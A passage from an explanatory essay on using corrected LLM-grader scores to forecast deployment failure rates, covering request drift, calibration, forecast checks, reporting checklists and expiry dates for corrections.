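People also change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. Someone whose coding assistant could write only short functions may give its successor a whole project, and an attacker whose method stops working will try another. A correction fitted before the new model's release is based on the old requests, so it can become unreliable as people's requests change.

This effect is hard to measure separately, but it could be large, judging by Williams and colleagues' figures. GPT-5.2's replay rate for help with violent crime rose from 6.2 per 100,000 on conversations presumably from GPT-5.1 to 26.2 on its own. That rise is steeper than the one for sexual content, though again a change in the replay software may be partly responsible.

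After releasing a model, a developer can measure the effect by replaying the model on messages from before and after the release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. This is too late to correct the forecast for that release, but the developer can use the result to decide how much to widen the interval for the next one.

### Why use a correction at all?

An imperfect correction can still be better than the raw score. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the 95% intervals around the raw grader scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while intervals that included the correction and its uncertainty contained it about 95% of the time. With reliable labels for 5% of the responses, the corrected scores ranked 99% of pairs of models correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader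 can replace a more expensive one, but it doesn't show that either agrees with people.

The best case for using corrections in deployment forecasts is that a developer can limit the damage from a bad one. The developer can refit the correction at every release to avoid extrapolating across several generations of models. It can also record each forecast before release and check it against new production data soon afterwards. Checking forecasts of rare failures takes a lot of data. If the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 conversations and the true rate is twice that, the developer needs about 45,000 conversations for an 80% chance of noticing.

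The developer should also compare the correction with the no-change forecast. A correction that does worse, as the three-point fit to the Challenging Prompts did, is worth keeping only if it often predicts large changes correctly.

### What should a published correction include?

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a checklist for reporting results from model graders. According to its checklist, testers should state which correction they used, whether the models share one calibration set, and how large that set is. They should also report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers. If these figures look bad, the paper recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

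A factor that converts test rates into deployment rates needs some further information:

- the users, products and weeks that the production data came from
- the versions of the system prompt, tools and grader
- the effective sample size, and the share of real inputs that match nothing in the test
- all earlier forecasts made with the correction, next to the actual rates and the no-change forecasts
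- the date and the events that end its validity

Reasons to doubt a correction include a new model, a new tool, a change to the system prompt or the grader, any training on the test prompts, and a failed check against fresh data. If the model is new, the developer can keep the old correction as long as the correction passes a check on the new model's responses.

Developers can use past drift to set an expiry date for a correction. If weekly failure rates in earlier deployments usually stayed within the published interval for eight weeks, the correction should expire after eight weeks unless the developer renews it with new data. Different failures may need different dates, because some failure rates are much more stable than others.

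Under Landesberg and Narayan's rule, a developer whose correction fails its check either recalibrates it or makes no claim about absolute rates. The developer can still publish the raw test score if it states that it currently has no reliable way to convert that score into a deployment rate.
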